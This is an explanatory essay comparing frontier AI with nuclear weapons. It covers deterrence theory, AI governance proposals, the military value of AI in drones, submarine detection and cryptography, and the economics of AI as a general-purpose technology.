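# Is AI as strategically significant as nuclear weapons, and can its development be restrained?

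## The comparison and the question it is meant to answer

Since 2023, company heads, politicians and scholars have compared advanced artificial intelligence (AI) with nuclear weapons, usually to make a point about policy. Some find the comparison hopeful because rival states agreed to limit the most destructive weapons ever built, and so could agree to limit AI. Others conclude that no great power will leave such a technology to its rival. Both groups start with a claim about strategic significance, meaning how much having a technology changes what a state can do to its rivals or withstand from them. They then make a claim about restraint, meaning any deliberate limit on building, spreading or using the technology. Most of the disagreement is about what the first claim implies for the second.

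### What nuclear weapons changed

A nuclear weapon gets its energy from splitting heavy atomic nuclei or fusing light ones. The bomb the United States dropped on Hiroshima in August 1945 exploded with the force of roughly 15,000 tons of TNT and wrecked most of the city. In 1954 American scientists tested a fusion weapon about a thousand times as powerful. Defence lost much of its value against such weapons because an attacker needed only a few to get through.

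Governments came to rely on deterrence, which means preventing an attack by threatening retaliation the attacker would find unbearable. The threat works only if the victim can still retaliate after being attacked. Strategists call this second-strike capability, and the United States and the Soviet Union built it by putting missiles in submarines and hardened underground silos. Once both had it, neither could disarm the other by firing first, and a few hundred extra warheads changed little. This condition is usually called mutual assured destruction.

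In 1957, Henry Kissinger identified a weakness in deterrence. An opponent might not believe a threat to start an all-out nuclear war, because such a war risked general ruin. In *Artificial Intelligence and Global Security*, a working paper for the Hoover Institution at Stanford, the historian Niall Ferguson (2026) recounts how the United States then moved towards "flexible response", adding smaller weapons to give itself options short of all-out war. Nuclear weapons were good at preventing the gravest attacks but much less useful for settling smaller disputes.

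Ferguson also notes that nuclear technology was used in weapons before it was used to generate power. Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann discovered nuclear fission in Berlin in 1938. The first bomb followed within a few years, but the first nuclear power station did not open until 1951. About 12,300 warheads exist today, compared with 436 working reactors. AI, by contrast, reached offices and homes before most armies had much use for it.

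### What frontier AI is

A frontier model is an AI model at or near the highest level of general capability reached so far. Developers make one by adjusting billions of numerical settings, called weights, until the model predicts text, images and computer code well, then training it further on tasks whose results they can grade. Training and running a model both take compute, the computing power that specialised chips supply. The finished model is a file that anyone with a copy and enough chips can run.

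At the end of 2026, the leading Western AI developers are Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. People use their models to write software, do research and carry out long tasks with little supervision. Some of these skills matter directly to security. Anthropic used Mythos Preview, a spring 2026 model it has since improved on, to find a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system that runs firewalls and other critical infrastructure. Ferguson reports Anthropic's estimate that others would match the model within six to 18 months.

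Most of those who first compared AI with the bomb had in mind a future system, commonly called artificial general intelligence (AGI). Definitions of AGI vary. Demis Hassabis, in *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age* (July 2026), defines it as a system with all the cognitive capabilities of the brain and thinks it is probably a few years off. Superintelligence usually means something well beyond AGI. Because the comparison began as a forecast, people could accept it and still think the chatbots of the day fairly harmless. That has become harder since Mythos. Ferguson applies nuclear language to a model that already exists.

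### How the comparison spread

In OpenAI's *Governance of superintelligence* (22 May 2023), Sam Altman, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever wrote that the world would probably need "something like an IAEA" for the most powerful systems. The International Atomic Energy Agency, founded in 1957, promotes peaceful nuclear technology and inspects nuclear sites to check that nobody diverts material to weapons. Altman, Brockman and Sutskever had in mind an authority that could inspect AI systems, demand audits and restrict deployment above some threshold of capability or compute. They also argued against trying to stop superintelligence altogether, because that would take "something like a global surveillance regime" and might fail even then.

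Eight days later Altman, Hassabis and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, joined hundreds of scientists in signing a one-sentence statement. According to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023), the signatories wanted the world to make it "a global priority" to reduce the danger that AI wipes out humanity, which they put in the same class as pandemics and nuclear war. They ranked the danger but took no position on arms races or treaties. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the center, went further and said the field needed the conversations that nuclear scientists had before the bomb existed.

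Hassabis was more guarded about institutions. He told The Guardian in October 2023 that he would start with a scientific panel like the one on climate change, add an international laboratory for AI safety research, and perhaps one day reach an equivalent of the IAEA. He said none of these models was "directly applicable".

The Manhattan Project, the secret American effort that produced the atomic bomb during the Second World War, entered the debate in November 2024. That month, the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, called for a "Manhattan Project-like program dedicated to racing to and acquiring" AGI. This was the first of 32 recommendations in its annual report, according to MeriTalk, a news site on government technology. The idea suited the political climate, as Axios (2025) found a broad appetite in both parties to outcompete China and little interest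 in regulating AI. In February 2025 the Energy Secretary, Chris Wright, called the AI race "Manhattan Project 2".

The IAEA and the Manhattan Project are both precedents from nuclear history, but they support opposite policies. Even the IAEA is a weaker precedent for slowing down than it may appear. In July 2026 Altman proposed a US-led international forum to set safety standards, naming the agency as one model along with aviation safety rules and financial standards. SiliconANGLE's *Sam Altman calls for US-led international forum to set global AI standards* (2026) reports that the agency policed civilian nuclear energy while the United States and the Soviet Union kept building their arsenals. An IAEA for AI could likewise inspect most of the world while the two leading states raced each other.

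By that summer the heads of the three companies no longer favored the same model for oversight. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) matched Altman with the IAEA and Amodei with the Federal Aviation Administration, because Amodei wants a federal agency that can block an AI model's release. Hassabis now looked to FINRA, through which American brokerage firms regulate themselves under federal oversight. His proposal starts with voluntary reviews up to 30 days before release. The new body could also coordinate a slowdown among the leading developers if the situation demanded one, a power the IAEA never had over the nuclear states.

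Governments were still only discussing how to govern AI. The United Nations opened its first Global Dialogue on AI Governance in Geneva in July 2026, and Brookings noted that China wanted to build an alternative set of institutions. AI had been compared to at least fifty other things, including electricity and contact with extraterrestrials, but Rebecca Gibbons (2026) judges in *The Manhattan Project Mindset* that the nuclear comparison has "won out".

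### What scholars have used it for

*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) gives the fullest account of the academic side. Sophia Hatz, of Uppsala University, searched two academic databases, a preprint server and the web for English-language work that paired AI with nuclear terms such as "arms control" or "nonproliferation", then followed up the reference lists. Hatz included only works that were mainly about AI risk or governance and drew explicitly on the nuclear domain. Hatz excluded those that discussed the analogy without engaging with a nuclear case or theory, made no recommendation, or only proposed extending existing agreements to cover a particular use such as autonomous weapons. The remaining 43 works fell into four problem areas.

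- **Early development of a transformative technology.** These authors study the years around 1945. Toby Ord, for instance, uses Soviet spying on the Manhattan Project to argue that secrecy would buy an AI developer little extra time for safety work.
- **International security and strategy.** Here the borrowed material is mostly deterrence theory. Hendrycks and colleagues rework mutual assured destruction into a proposal in which states deter a bid for AI dominance by threatening the infrastructure behind it.
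- **International institutions and agreements.** The IAEA is a frequent model, and most who examine it stress its limits, since software is harder to monitor than uranium and the agency has had trouble enforcing its own rules.
- **Domestic safety regulation.** Nuclear power plants, rather than bombs, are the precedent, along with the law on who pays after an accident.

Writers in this literature who use "the nuclear analogy" are thus often talking about different things. They do tend to agree that AI competition as a whole is not an arms race, because AI is a general-purpose technology, used across most of the economy and making other inventions possible. An arms race in military AI could still take place within that competition.

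Hatz's main finding is that an analogy can be useful without close similarity. Nuclear strategy supplies a vocabulary for describing competition over AI, including how it differs from nuclear competition. Nuclear history also supplies warnings. In 1946 the United States proposed the Baruch Plan for international control of atomic energy, and the Soviet Union rejected it as a way to lock in American dominance. A proposal that locks in one country's lead in AI might be rejected for the same reason. Even though the plan failed, the fact that statesmen discussed it makes it easier to discuss bold plans now. Differences between the two technologies can even make nuclear history more useful as a warning, because they can show that a policy that worked for nuclear weapons would fail for AI.

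This is a persuasive defence of studying the nuclear record, but it gives much less support for using that record to predict whether states will restrain AI. Hatz's selection rules favoured writers who had drawn recommendations from nuclear history, and she reports that Zaidi and Dafoe, two of the authors she reviews, caution that the record is a sample of one.

### Different kinds of limit

People who agree that AI needs "something like what we did with nuclear weapons" may want very different kinds of restraint. The 1972 Incidents at Sea Agreement between the United States and the Soviet Union is a mild example. Kevin Klyman and Raphael Piliero (2024), in *AI and the A-bomb*, point out that it governs behaviour, such as how close ships may come to each other, rather than the ships themselves. They think this helped it last as the technology changed.

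A pause is a halt to developing AI systems more capable than existing ones, either for a set time or until certain conditions are met. In the spring of 2023, Elon Musk and many others signed an open letter asking for a six-month pause, as TechTarget reported. The leading developers carried on. At Davos in January 2026, Hassabis gave a pause conditional support. An interviewer asked whether he would advocate one if every other big AI company in the world were willing, and he replied, "I think so." Robert Wright describes the exchange in a newsletter excerpted in *Hassabis on the future of AI* (2026).

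Arms control is an agreement between rivals to limit the weapons or military capabilities they hold, test or use. Under the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty of 1987, the United States and the Soviet Union destroyed their ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres. Both kept thousands of other nuclear weapons and the right to improve them.

Non-proliferation means keeping a technology from spreading to states or groups that do not yet have it. In June 2026, for example, the US Commerce Department restricted foreign access to Anthropic's strongest models but did not limit what the company could build next. Anthropic pulled the models, then spent two and a half weeks negotiating their release with no established procedure to follow, according to Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026).

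A government can therefore race and pursue non-proliferation at the same time. Anthropic recommended much the same combination in May 2026 when, according to Ferguson, it urged Washington to further restrict China's access to American compute and secure a lead of 12 to 24 months. Ferguson also wants non-proliferation, but as a joint project in which the United States and China keep Mythos-level models from everyone else and accept limits on their own rivalry.

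### Four positions

The table sets out four answers to the question of what the comparison implies, each with someone who comes close to holding it.

| Position | Holder | Argument |
|---|---|---|
| AI is comparable, so restraint is possible | Ferguson | The superpowers moved from brinkmanship to arms control over nuclear weapons, and the United States and China should now do so over AI. |
| AI is comparable, so states will race | The U.S.-China Commission, as reported by MeriTalk | Congress should fund a new Manhattan Project to acquire AGI. |
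| AI is not comparable, so restraint will fail | Klyman and Piliero | AI development is too dispersed, and models are too easy to copy, for nuclear-style controls to contain them. |
| AI is not comparable, so there is less reason to race | Gibbons | Nuclear analogies are steering policy off course, and the government needs time to deal with AI's dangers. |

These labels don't quite fit the people they describe. The Commission recommended a race and did not strictly predict one, although a crash programme makes sense mainly if you expect your rival to race too. Klyman and Piliero reject the nuclear playbook, but they want Washington and Beijing to negotiate and suggest a joint promise to limit the use of AI in influence operations. Gibbons keeps part of the analogy, because a president with sole authority to launch missiles and a chief executive who decides to release a model both hold a great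 deal of power alone. *Today's AI Threat*, in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, states the worry about racing more directly. It warns that equating AI with a nuclear attack could revive the all-or-nothing thinking of the arms race.

Ferguson and the Commission start from the same premise but disagree about what a lead is worth. The Commission's goal is to reach AGI first. Ferguson thinks that the American lead gives China a rational fear of attack, and that Beijing might respond by taking control of Taiwan, where nearly all the most advanced chips are made. Nuclear history does not settle the disagreement, because it includes both a crash programme and, decades later, treaties. It also poses a problem for Ferguson, because by his own account the Soviet Union would not discuss limits until it had caught up, and China has not caught up. He answers that China should negotiate now because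 it is behind and therefore exposed. That may be right, but it means his hope for an early agreement depends on a difference between the two cases.

The two positions that reject the comparison rest on different features of AI. Klyman and Piliero look at who makes it and how it spreads. Firms produced 51 notable machine-learning models in 2023 and governments produced two; the same system that helps a chemist find a drug could help a terrorist make a nerve agent; and once a developer releases a model openly, nobody can recall it. The one similarity they accept is that advanced chips, like enriched uranium, are a finite physical input. The Bulletin article focuses on the kind of harm AI could do, which it likens more to the slow, tangled disruption of a nuclear winter than to the blast of a warhead. Both positions could be correct, since AI might be very hard to contain and also a poor thing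 to race for.

"Comparable" therefore combines at least three questions: how much advantage the technology gives a state over its rivals, how much the state's economy would lose by limiting it, and whether outsiders can find and withhold the ingredients. AI could match nuclear weapons on the first and differ on the other two. Governments would then have the same motive to race as in the 1940s, but their economies would lose more if they stopped, and they would have fewer ways to check that the other side had stopped too.

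## Military value: does AI give the kind of advantage the bomb gave?

Nuclear weapons were militarily valuable because one bomb could destroy a city, military power changed suddenly, even a crude bomb was effective, and nobody could reliably defend against it. The bomb did not give the United States a lasting lead, because the Soviet Union tested its own in 1949. AI may match the bomb on some of these points and fall short on others, so each should be assessed separately.

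### Why the bomb made victory pointless

By 1945 bombers could already level a city with ordinary explosives and incendiaries. The American strategist Bernard Brodie (1946) argued in *Implications for Military Policy* that the atomic bomb changed how long this took. Strategic bombing had worked by wearing an enemy down over months and years, while fighter planes and anti-aircraft guns inflicted losses on the attacker. With atomic bombs, a few aircraft could do the same damage in a day.

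Many of the scientists who built the bomb thought it favoured whoever struck first. Robert Oppenheimer, who ran the laboratory that designed it, called it "a weapon for aggressors". Brodie answered that this held only if the aggressor did not have to fear retaliation. If the victim could hit back, even a victorious attacker would suffer far more physical destruction than any defeated country in history, and no victory could be worth that. A good chance of retaliation, or even the attacker's belief in one, would be enough to deter. Brodie concluded that the United States should first make sure it could retaliate, and that armed forces now existed mainly to avert wars. Once both sides could retaliate, it would matter relatively little which of them had more bombs.

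Robert Jervis, a political scientist at Columbia University, developed this into a full theory in *The Meaning of the Nuclear Revolution* (1989). As Nina Tannenwald explains in Francis Gavin's *Book Review Roundtable* on the book, Jervis starts from the second-strike capability that both superpowers had built. Even the loser of a war could destroy the winner's society, so neither could win in any useful sense, however large its arsenal. Jervis expected states in this position to stay at peace, have few crises, and reach political outcomes that depended little on the military balance.

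The record only partly fits the theory. The superpowers never fought each other directly, and no state has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945. But nuclear-armed states kept large conventional forces, sought nuclear superiority and worked on missile defences, all of which would be pointless if the theory were right. In 2002 George W. Bush took the United States out of the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, which had kept both sides vulnerable by limiting such defences. Jervis thought that leaders were still applying ideas from before the bomb, and Tannenwald adds that they found vulnerability politically and psychologically unacceptable. Other scholars think the Cold War balance was more delicate than Jervis allowed. Either way, governments have spent decades looking for a way out of mutual vulnerability, and some will hope that AI provides one.

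### How AI compares

AI does harm indirectly, through the weapons it helps engineers design, the computer systems it helps intruders enter and the drones it steers, so its destructive power depends on what those can do. The harm could be very great if a model helped someone make a pathogen, but no existing AI system threatens a country with ruin within hours, as a single nuclear missile submarine does.

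The two technologies also differ in how suddenly they change things. Everyone could see what had happened at Hiroshima, and Japan surrendered within days. According to an essay from the Modern War Institute at West Point, the US Army's academy, electricity and the internet took years or decades to spread, and a state's ability to absorb such a technology often matters more than inventing it. A breakthrough in AI may also be hard to see from outside. American aircraft detected the first Soviet nuclear test by catching radioactive particles on paper filters, and some officials in Washington still refused to believe it. There is no comparable way to detect superintelligence. One state could therefore gain a large lead in secret, or its rival could panic over a lead that doesn't exist. Brodie thought a concealed monopoly of the bomb would be among the most disastrous situations imaginable.

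Nuclear weapons and AI differ most in how much old versions are worth. In *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance*, Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn (2025) describe the value of acquiring nuclear weapons as binary, because a state either has them or doesn't. Even an old, crude bomb changes how other states treat its owner. Horowitz and Kahn cite the Israeli and American strikes on Iranian nuclear sites in June 2025, which followed decades of worry that Iran might build a bomb. Old machine guns and aircraft carriers have no such effect, and neither does old AI. The value of AI is continuous, rising and falling with how well the system performs. An army using a 2023 model against an opponent with a 2026 model gains little from having AI.

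Brodie's reasoning implies that "binary" is a little too simple even for the bomb's value. A state with one warhead that its enemy can destroy on the ground may have made itself a target. The value jumps again when the state can retaliate after an attack, and then levels off. AI has no known level at which more capability stops being useful, so falling behind is always a disadvantage.

AI can also help defenders, whereas no one has built a shield that can protect a country's cities from a large nuclear attack. A model that finds a flaw in a program helps the program's owners repair it as well as helping intruders exploit it. Leads in AI have also been short so far. Anthropic expected others to match Mythos Preview within six to 18 months, while the American nuclear monopoly lasted four years.

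Horowitz and Kahn allow one exception. A breakthrough to superintelligence might have a binary effect by giving its creator a lasting first-mover advantage, although they consider the concept ambiguous and unproven. This is a large exception because they make a strong case about the AI that armies use today but do not rule out the forecast that prompted the comparison with nuclear weapons.

### How gradual progress could bring a sudden advantage

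AI might upset the military balance without superintelligence. *AI and International Security*, an OpenAI paper by Pruet, Makanju and colleagues (2026), distinguishes a world in which capabilities rise gently with computing power from one in which they jump. A state that is behind has time to respond and little reason to attack if capabilities rise gently, but waiting becomes more dangerous for it if they jump. "Spiky" AI is an intermediate case, extraordinary in a few areas, such as cybersecurity, and ordinary elsewhere.

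Steady improvement can produce a jump, as they show with an example from military planning. Some moves look attractive but have bad consequences several decisions later. Suppose a trap closes on the eighth decision. A planning system that improves from looking five decisions ahead to seven will still fall into it. With one more step, the system can detect the trap and perhaps set one for an opponent that can't look as far ahead.

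Nuclear deterrence may fail only past a certain threshold. A sensor network that finds half of a country's submarines leaves its deterrent in place, but one that finds all of them might not. Undermining deterrence is the main way AI could give a state a decisive advantage, meaning a lead large enough to impose its will on all rivals, including nuclear-armed ones. Sam Winter-Levy argues in an interview with the careers organisation 80,000 Hours that AI's economic and military gains will not let one state dominate another as long as nuclear deterrence holds.

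### A century of undersea science in ten years

Pruet and colleagues illustrate the danger with a hypothetical about submarines, in which by 2030 AI makes undersea sensing advance ten times faster than before. Ten years at that rate equal a century at the old one, so in 2040 the science would be where planners had expected it to be in 2130. The US Navy plans to build twelve Columbia-class missile submarines. Before the last one first deploys, the science would be fifty years beyond what planners expected at the end of that submarine's service life. A submarine's hull and machinery have to last for decades, and the navy can't redesign them every time detection improves.

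The United States, Britain, France and Russia all depend on submarines being hard to find. Researchers have long tried to use AI to detect the faint magnetic disturbance caused by a submarine's metal hull. Superconducting sensors are very good at detecting it, but they need extreme cold. AI has shown promise in the search for materials that superconduct at higher temperatures, which would make these sensors easier to deploy at sea. However, Pruet and colleagues knew of no confirmed breakthrough in February 2026.

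Their example shows that a weapon built to last half a century depends on an assumption about the speed of science, but not that the assumption will fail. The factor of ten is a supposition, and experts disagreed widely about whether AI would speed up science that much. Microsoft's chief executive wanted to fit 250 years of chemistry and materials science into 25, while the computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan warned that better predictions from wrong theories could slow science down. Faster science also wouldn't guarantee equally fast progress in detecting submarines. Physical limits may make some signals too faint to use, and the people who hide submarines would benefit from the faster science too.

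### Could an AI lead pay for a disarming strike?

Govind Pimpale, a research fellow at the Foundation for American Innovation, a US think tank, starts from money. Pimpale (2026), in *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence*, lists what an attacker would have to do to disarm a nuclear rival:

- prevent "launch on warning", in which the victim fires back on sensor data before any warhead lands
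- find and destroy every missile submarine
- find and destroy every mobile launcher
- destroy every hardened silo
- shoot down whatever missiles survive
- overcome the taboo against using nuclear weapons.

Pimpale thinks that physics allows all of this but cost has prevented it. The relevant measure is the cost-exchange ratio, or how much one side must spend to cancel out each extra weapon the other side builds. If a missile costs $1 million and the interceptor that stops it costs $10 million, the side building missiles has the advantage. Pimpale expects that by the mid-2030s AI could do most of the intellectual work in making military hardware, in effect giving the leading state a huge supply of cheap engineers. If that state's interceptors then cost $100,000 while its rival's missiles still cost $1 million, the leading state has the advantage.

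A fall from $10 million to $100,000 is a hundredfold saving, which is more than the article forecasts. Pimpale predicts a saving of one order of magnitude, or tenfold, which would only bring the interceptor down to the price of the missile. A longer version of the argument, *Can AI Enable Nuclear Counterforce Strike?*, refers to "orders of magnitude", which would be enough to reach $100,000.

Even a tenfold saving would be hard to achieve. Pimpale looks at the accounts of two launch companies, Rocket Lab and Firefly Aerospace, which spend 28–48% of their money on research and development and another 21–22% on administration and sales. If AI did all of that work for free, the companies would still have to pay for production and launches, which make up the other 31–51%. Pimpale responds that AI would make components cheaper too. A star tracker, which tells a satellite which way it is pointing,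 can cost over $100,000 even though its parts may cost only a few thousand, because the manufacturer has to recover its research and testing costs from a small number of sales. Defence products also carry heavy costs for documentation and security clearances. A large saving is therefore plausible, but the argument depends on a very large one.

Satellite radar can sometimes detect the wake of a moving submarine. Satellites that measure depth with light pulses could find stationary submarines down to about 200 metres in clear weather. Pimpale accepts that both methods give only temporary sightings. Continuous tracking would require underwater drones that can operate by themselves for long periods, and today's drones are not good enough. The Modern War Institute essay reports that Chinese analysts have discussed using groups of such drones to follow American submarines through narrow passages.

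AI could also help the side that is hiding. Underwater drones could imitate the signature of a missile submarine, and software could insert false images into satellite data. Perry World House's *Exploring the Implications of Military Artificial Intelligence for Deterrence* summarises Edward Geist's prediction that AI will work as a "fog of war machine" that improves deception more than detection. Nobody knows which side would gain more, but an attacker would need detection to be far ahead of deception, because the defender only needs some of its submarines to stay hidden.

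One submarine can carry hundreds of warheads, so an attacker would have to destroy every submarine within minutes. *Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike*, an online essay, notes that a sensor may only narrow a submarine's position down to an area. The attacker would then have to use warheads to cover large stretches of ocean, which would be especially hard for China because it has only about 600 warheads in total.

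An attack that must destroy every submarine and mobile launcher can easily fail even when each attempt is very likely to succeed. Suppose a rival has twelve submarines at sea, and an attacker has a 95% chance of destroying each one, independently of the others. The chance of destroying all twelve is 0.95^12, or about 54%. At 99% per submarine, it rises to about 89%. If the rival also has a hundred mobile launchers, each with a 99% chance of being destroyed, the chance of destroying every target drops to about 32%. Missile defence could make up for some misses, which is why cheap interceptors are so important to Pimpale's case. The attempts also might not be independent, since a single hidden fault could make many of them fail together.

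The attacker also can't rehearse against the real target. According to a summary of the interview *Sam Winter-Levy and Nikita Lalwani on how AI won’t end nuclear deterrence*, the two put much weight on this. A leader would have to risk the country on a plan that had worked only in simulation.

A state that expected a rival's lead in AI to threaten its nuclear deterrent could build more silos, submarines and launchers. Pimpale doubts this would work for long, because each new silo might cost the state more than the AI leader would spend to defeat it. But many of the responses that Winter-Levy and Lalwani list are cheap and need little AI. Mobile launchers can hide in tunnels, move at night and travel among decoys, and a state can attack the satellites that look for them. Governments can also arrange for retaliation to go ahead after their leaders are dead. British submarines carry a "letter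 of last resort" from the prime minister, and the Soviet Union built a semi-automatic system known as Dead Hand. Winter-Levy and Lalwani consider a cyber attack on the networks between leaders and their weapons the most plausible way to prevent retaliation, although an attacker could not test the malware on the real target.

The attacker would also need years to build radar constellations and put tens of thousands of interceptors in orbit, and the rival could watch them go up. A lead of six to 18 months is too short unless AI speeds up construction and launches as well as design. Pimpale's scenario therefore requires a wide and lasting AI gap. Such a gap is possible, particularly if better AI helps its owner build still better AI, but no evidence so far establishes that one will develop.

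Fear of such a gap could do damage much sooner, by making nuclear war more likely even if AI gives no one a decisive advantage. Pimpale expects worried states to enlarge their arsenals, shorten the time they allow for decisions and rely more on launch on warning. Some may threaten or sabotage a rival's AI projects. Brodie wrote of retaliation that "the prediction is more important than the fact", and expecting to lose the ability to retaliate may likewise matter more than actually losing it.

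### What AI has done in war so far

The war in Ukraine offers the most evidence. *The Strategic Logic of the AI Arms Race*, a 2026 essay by Charles Ferguson (not the historian), gives figures largely from Ukrainian officials. Ukraine carried out more than 800,000 successful drone strikes in 2025, and drones now account for 70–80% of Russian casualties. Ukrainian forces use AI on satellite images, drone video and hacked cameras to find targets almost in real time.

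It is less clear how much of this is due to AI. Paul Scharre, who led the Pentagon team behind its first policy on autonomous weapons, told Luisa Rodriguez in October 2025 that people still controlled most of the drones remotely and that the drones did not really cooperate with one another. Eight months later, Charles Ferguson described them as increasingly under AI control. Scharre also thinks drones help keep the front lines static, because each side can see the other gathering troops for an assault. At sea, Ukraine spent a few tens of millions of dollars on explosive drone boats, which sank or damaged warships worth hundreds of millions and effectively neutralised Russia's Black Sea fleet.

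This is a major change in how armies fight, but not a decisive advantage, since after more than four years neither side has been able to force the other to accept its terms. Russia also adopted drones on a large scale, and Ukrainian producers now revise their designs within weeks to keep up. The fighting has not put Russia's nuclear forces out of action.

The American war with Iran in 2026 suggests that having the best AI models is of limited use to a military that hasn't reorganised around them. The United States had the world's strongest AI industry and, in Charles Ferguson's judgment, lost a war it should have won. Ferguson blames expensive crewed ships and aircraft and a shortage of drones. Three months before the war, the Pentagon published a plan to raise production to 300,000 drones by 2027, about a twentieth of what Ukraine was making. Ferguson believes that a modernised force launching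 tens of thousands of coordinated drones a day would have won. No one has tried this, and whether the United States lost is debatable. Richard Danzig, a former Secretary of the Navy, told Pruet and colleagues that AI's effect on the military depends mainly on "the assimilation process".

US defence spending also suggests that officials did not see AI as decisive. Scharre put AI at roughly 1% of the US defence budget in late 2025 and described the contest with China as a competition over adoption, not an arms race in spending. The figure understates what the Pentagon can draw on, because private companies pay for most AI development. Pruet and colleagues estimate that the largest American cloud companies were spending several hundred billion dollars on AI infrastructure in 2025, compared with about $140 billion for all the Pentagon's research, development and testing. Still, a government that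 expected AI to decide the balance of power soon would probably have spent more than 1% of its defence budget on it. This is evidence only of what officials believed in 2025, and they may have been slow to recognise AI's importance.

### Computer networks and codes

AI's military effects may arrive fastest in cyberspace, because software needs no factory or supply line. In August 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and more than 100 other companies warned in a joint letter that organisations had only months to prepare for AI-enabled attacks, and that hospitals and water treatment plants were among the likely targets (beSpacific, *OpenAI, Anthropic issue dire cyber threat warning*, 2026). They also described a "defenders' window" in which AI could help fix weaknesses that had built up for years (Insurance Journal, *OpenAI, Anthropic Urge Cyber Defense Action as AI Models Improve*, 2026). If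 the companies are right, whoever acts first gains an advantage that shrinks as others repair their systems.

AI's most bomb-like result so far is in cryptography, the mathematics that keeps messages secret and proves who sent them. The first signs came in July, when Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) reported that researchers using Mythos Preview had found better attacks on HAWK, a new digital signature scheme, and on a deliberately weakened version of AES, the most widely used cipher of its type. Neither attack affected a system in use.

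The next discoveries did concern systems in use. On 5 December, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) jointly disclosed that, while testing unreleased models, each had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They had told the US government and were withholding their methods. Three days earlier, the National Security Agency (NSA) had urged operators of the government's most sensitive networks, which it is responsible for protecting, to switch to newer codes immediately. The agency has warned that adversaries are already collecting encrypted information to read later (Tsai, 2026, *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory*). British officials confirmed the companies' discovery and, like the companies, saw no immediate threat.

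This is sudden, unlike drones, because once somebody finds a weakness that was always in the mathematics, every system that relies on that mathematics is exposed at once. In February, Pruet and colleagues had still called it an open question whether AI could make surprise discoveries of this sort.

But the discovery differs from the bomb in that a defence is available and a lead may not last long. The newer "post-quantum" standards, designed to withstand quantum computers, use different mathematics and do not share the weaknesses. Anthropic and OpenAI plan to move their systems to them by the first half of 2027. Two companies reached such results independently, which suggests that other developers with similar models could too, and the statement says that "American labs are not the only research labs".

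A state that alone found such a weakness and kept it secret would gain a great deal. It could read messages that its rivals believed were safe, including old ones it had stored, and perhaps forge new ones in a crisis. Forged orders or warnings could set off the kind of escalation that deterrence is supposed to prevent. Such secrets can last. Britain's signals intelligence agency discovered public-key cryptography, the basis of much secure communication online, and hid it for years. The state would keep its advantage until its rivals changed their codes. Even before then, the rivals would still have submarines at sea, whose crews might already have orders for what to do if they lost contact with home.

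## Civilian value: a weapon compared with a general-purpose technology

Companies buy AI models to write ordinary software, and some of the same models can find holes in a firewall. Nuclear warheads have no such commercial use. A state that limits a weapon gives up some military power, but if it limits a technology its whole economy uses, it also gives up income, including the taxes that pay for its armed forces.

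### Does each technology count as general-purpose?

The economists Timothy Bresnahan and Manuel Trajtenberg introduced the idea of a general-purpose technology in 1995. According to *Measuring artificial intelligence* (2022), such a technology usually meets three criteria: it spreads throughout the economy, it keeps improving rapidly, and it makes other industries more productive by giving them something to build on. Electricity is a standard example. The benefits come slowly because other people have to invent things that use the technology and then reorganise their work. *Engines of Power* (2021) recounts that factories got most of the benefit of electricity only after their owners rebuilt them so that each machine had its own motor.

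*AI and the Economy* (2026) concludes that AI meets all three criteria for a general-purpose technology. Nearly every sector has a use for it, it improves as compute, algorithms and data grow, and it supports new work in fields such as medicine and transport. This conclusion was more contentious a few years ago. *Position* (2023), a critique of common claims about language models, applied a stricter list of four criteria, which only 24 technologies meet, including the wheel and the printing press. One criterion is that the technology must be a single, recognisable thing, and language models arguably were not. This objection about where one technology ends and another begins matters less for restraint than how much of the economy would be affected if AI stopped improving.

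Nuclear technology fails the first criterion. Horowitz and Kahn note that it supplies less than 10% of the world's energy. Hospitals use radioactive isotopes to find and treat cancer, and navies use reactors to power submarines, but outside a few countries such as France, most industries would operate much as they do now without it. Nuclear weapons earn no revenue, and their owners have to guard, maintain and eventually replace them. A treaty that retires warheads can therefore save money, whereas one that stopped AI companies from building better models would cost them sales.

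The contrast was less obvious when governments negotiated the main nuclear treaties, because in the 1950s and 1960s many officials expected atomic energy to transform their economies. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 therefore kept most countries from acquiring the bomb but affirmed their right to peaceful nuclear energy. Governments accepted limits on a technology they thought would be economically vital, as long as they could still use the valuable part. It is harder to tell whether a treaty could limit AI and still leave a valuable part alone.

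### Who pays

The Manhattan Project had no customers. The US government paid for it, spending about $2 billion by the end of 1945, or somewhat more than $30 billion in today's prices.

Private companies pay for most frontier AI. In February 2026 Amazon told investors it planned about $200 billion of capital spending for the year, and Alphabet, which owns Google, planned $175–185 billion. Much of the money was for AI data centres and chips, though the totals include other things, such as Amazon's warehouses. Either budget would have paid for the Manhattan Project several times over.

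AI products have gained customers quickly. OpenAI said in October 2025 that more than 800 million people used ChatGPT every week. Amodei told the podcast host Dwarkesh Patel in February 2026 that Anthropic's annualised revenue had grown roughly tenfold a year, from about $100 million at the end of 2023 to $9–10 billion at the end of 2025. Such revenue is still small compared with the industry's spending on data centres. Investors are paying largely for expected future sales, many of which depend on models that do not exist yet. A limit on new models would therefore threaten the industry's funding well before it took anything away from existing customers.

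### Thompson: only a mass market can pay for this

A dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon brought the question of funding into the argument about nuclear weapons. Anthropic refused to drop contract terms that barred the use of its models for mass surveillance and autonomous weapons. Early in 2026 the Department of War, as the Pentagon now calls itself, responded by declaring the company a supply-chain risk, a label that Congress had created to keep Chinese components out of American military equipment. The dispute raised an obvious question, which became the title of Noahpinion's *If AI is a weapon, why don't we regulate it like one?*

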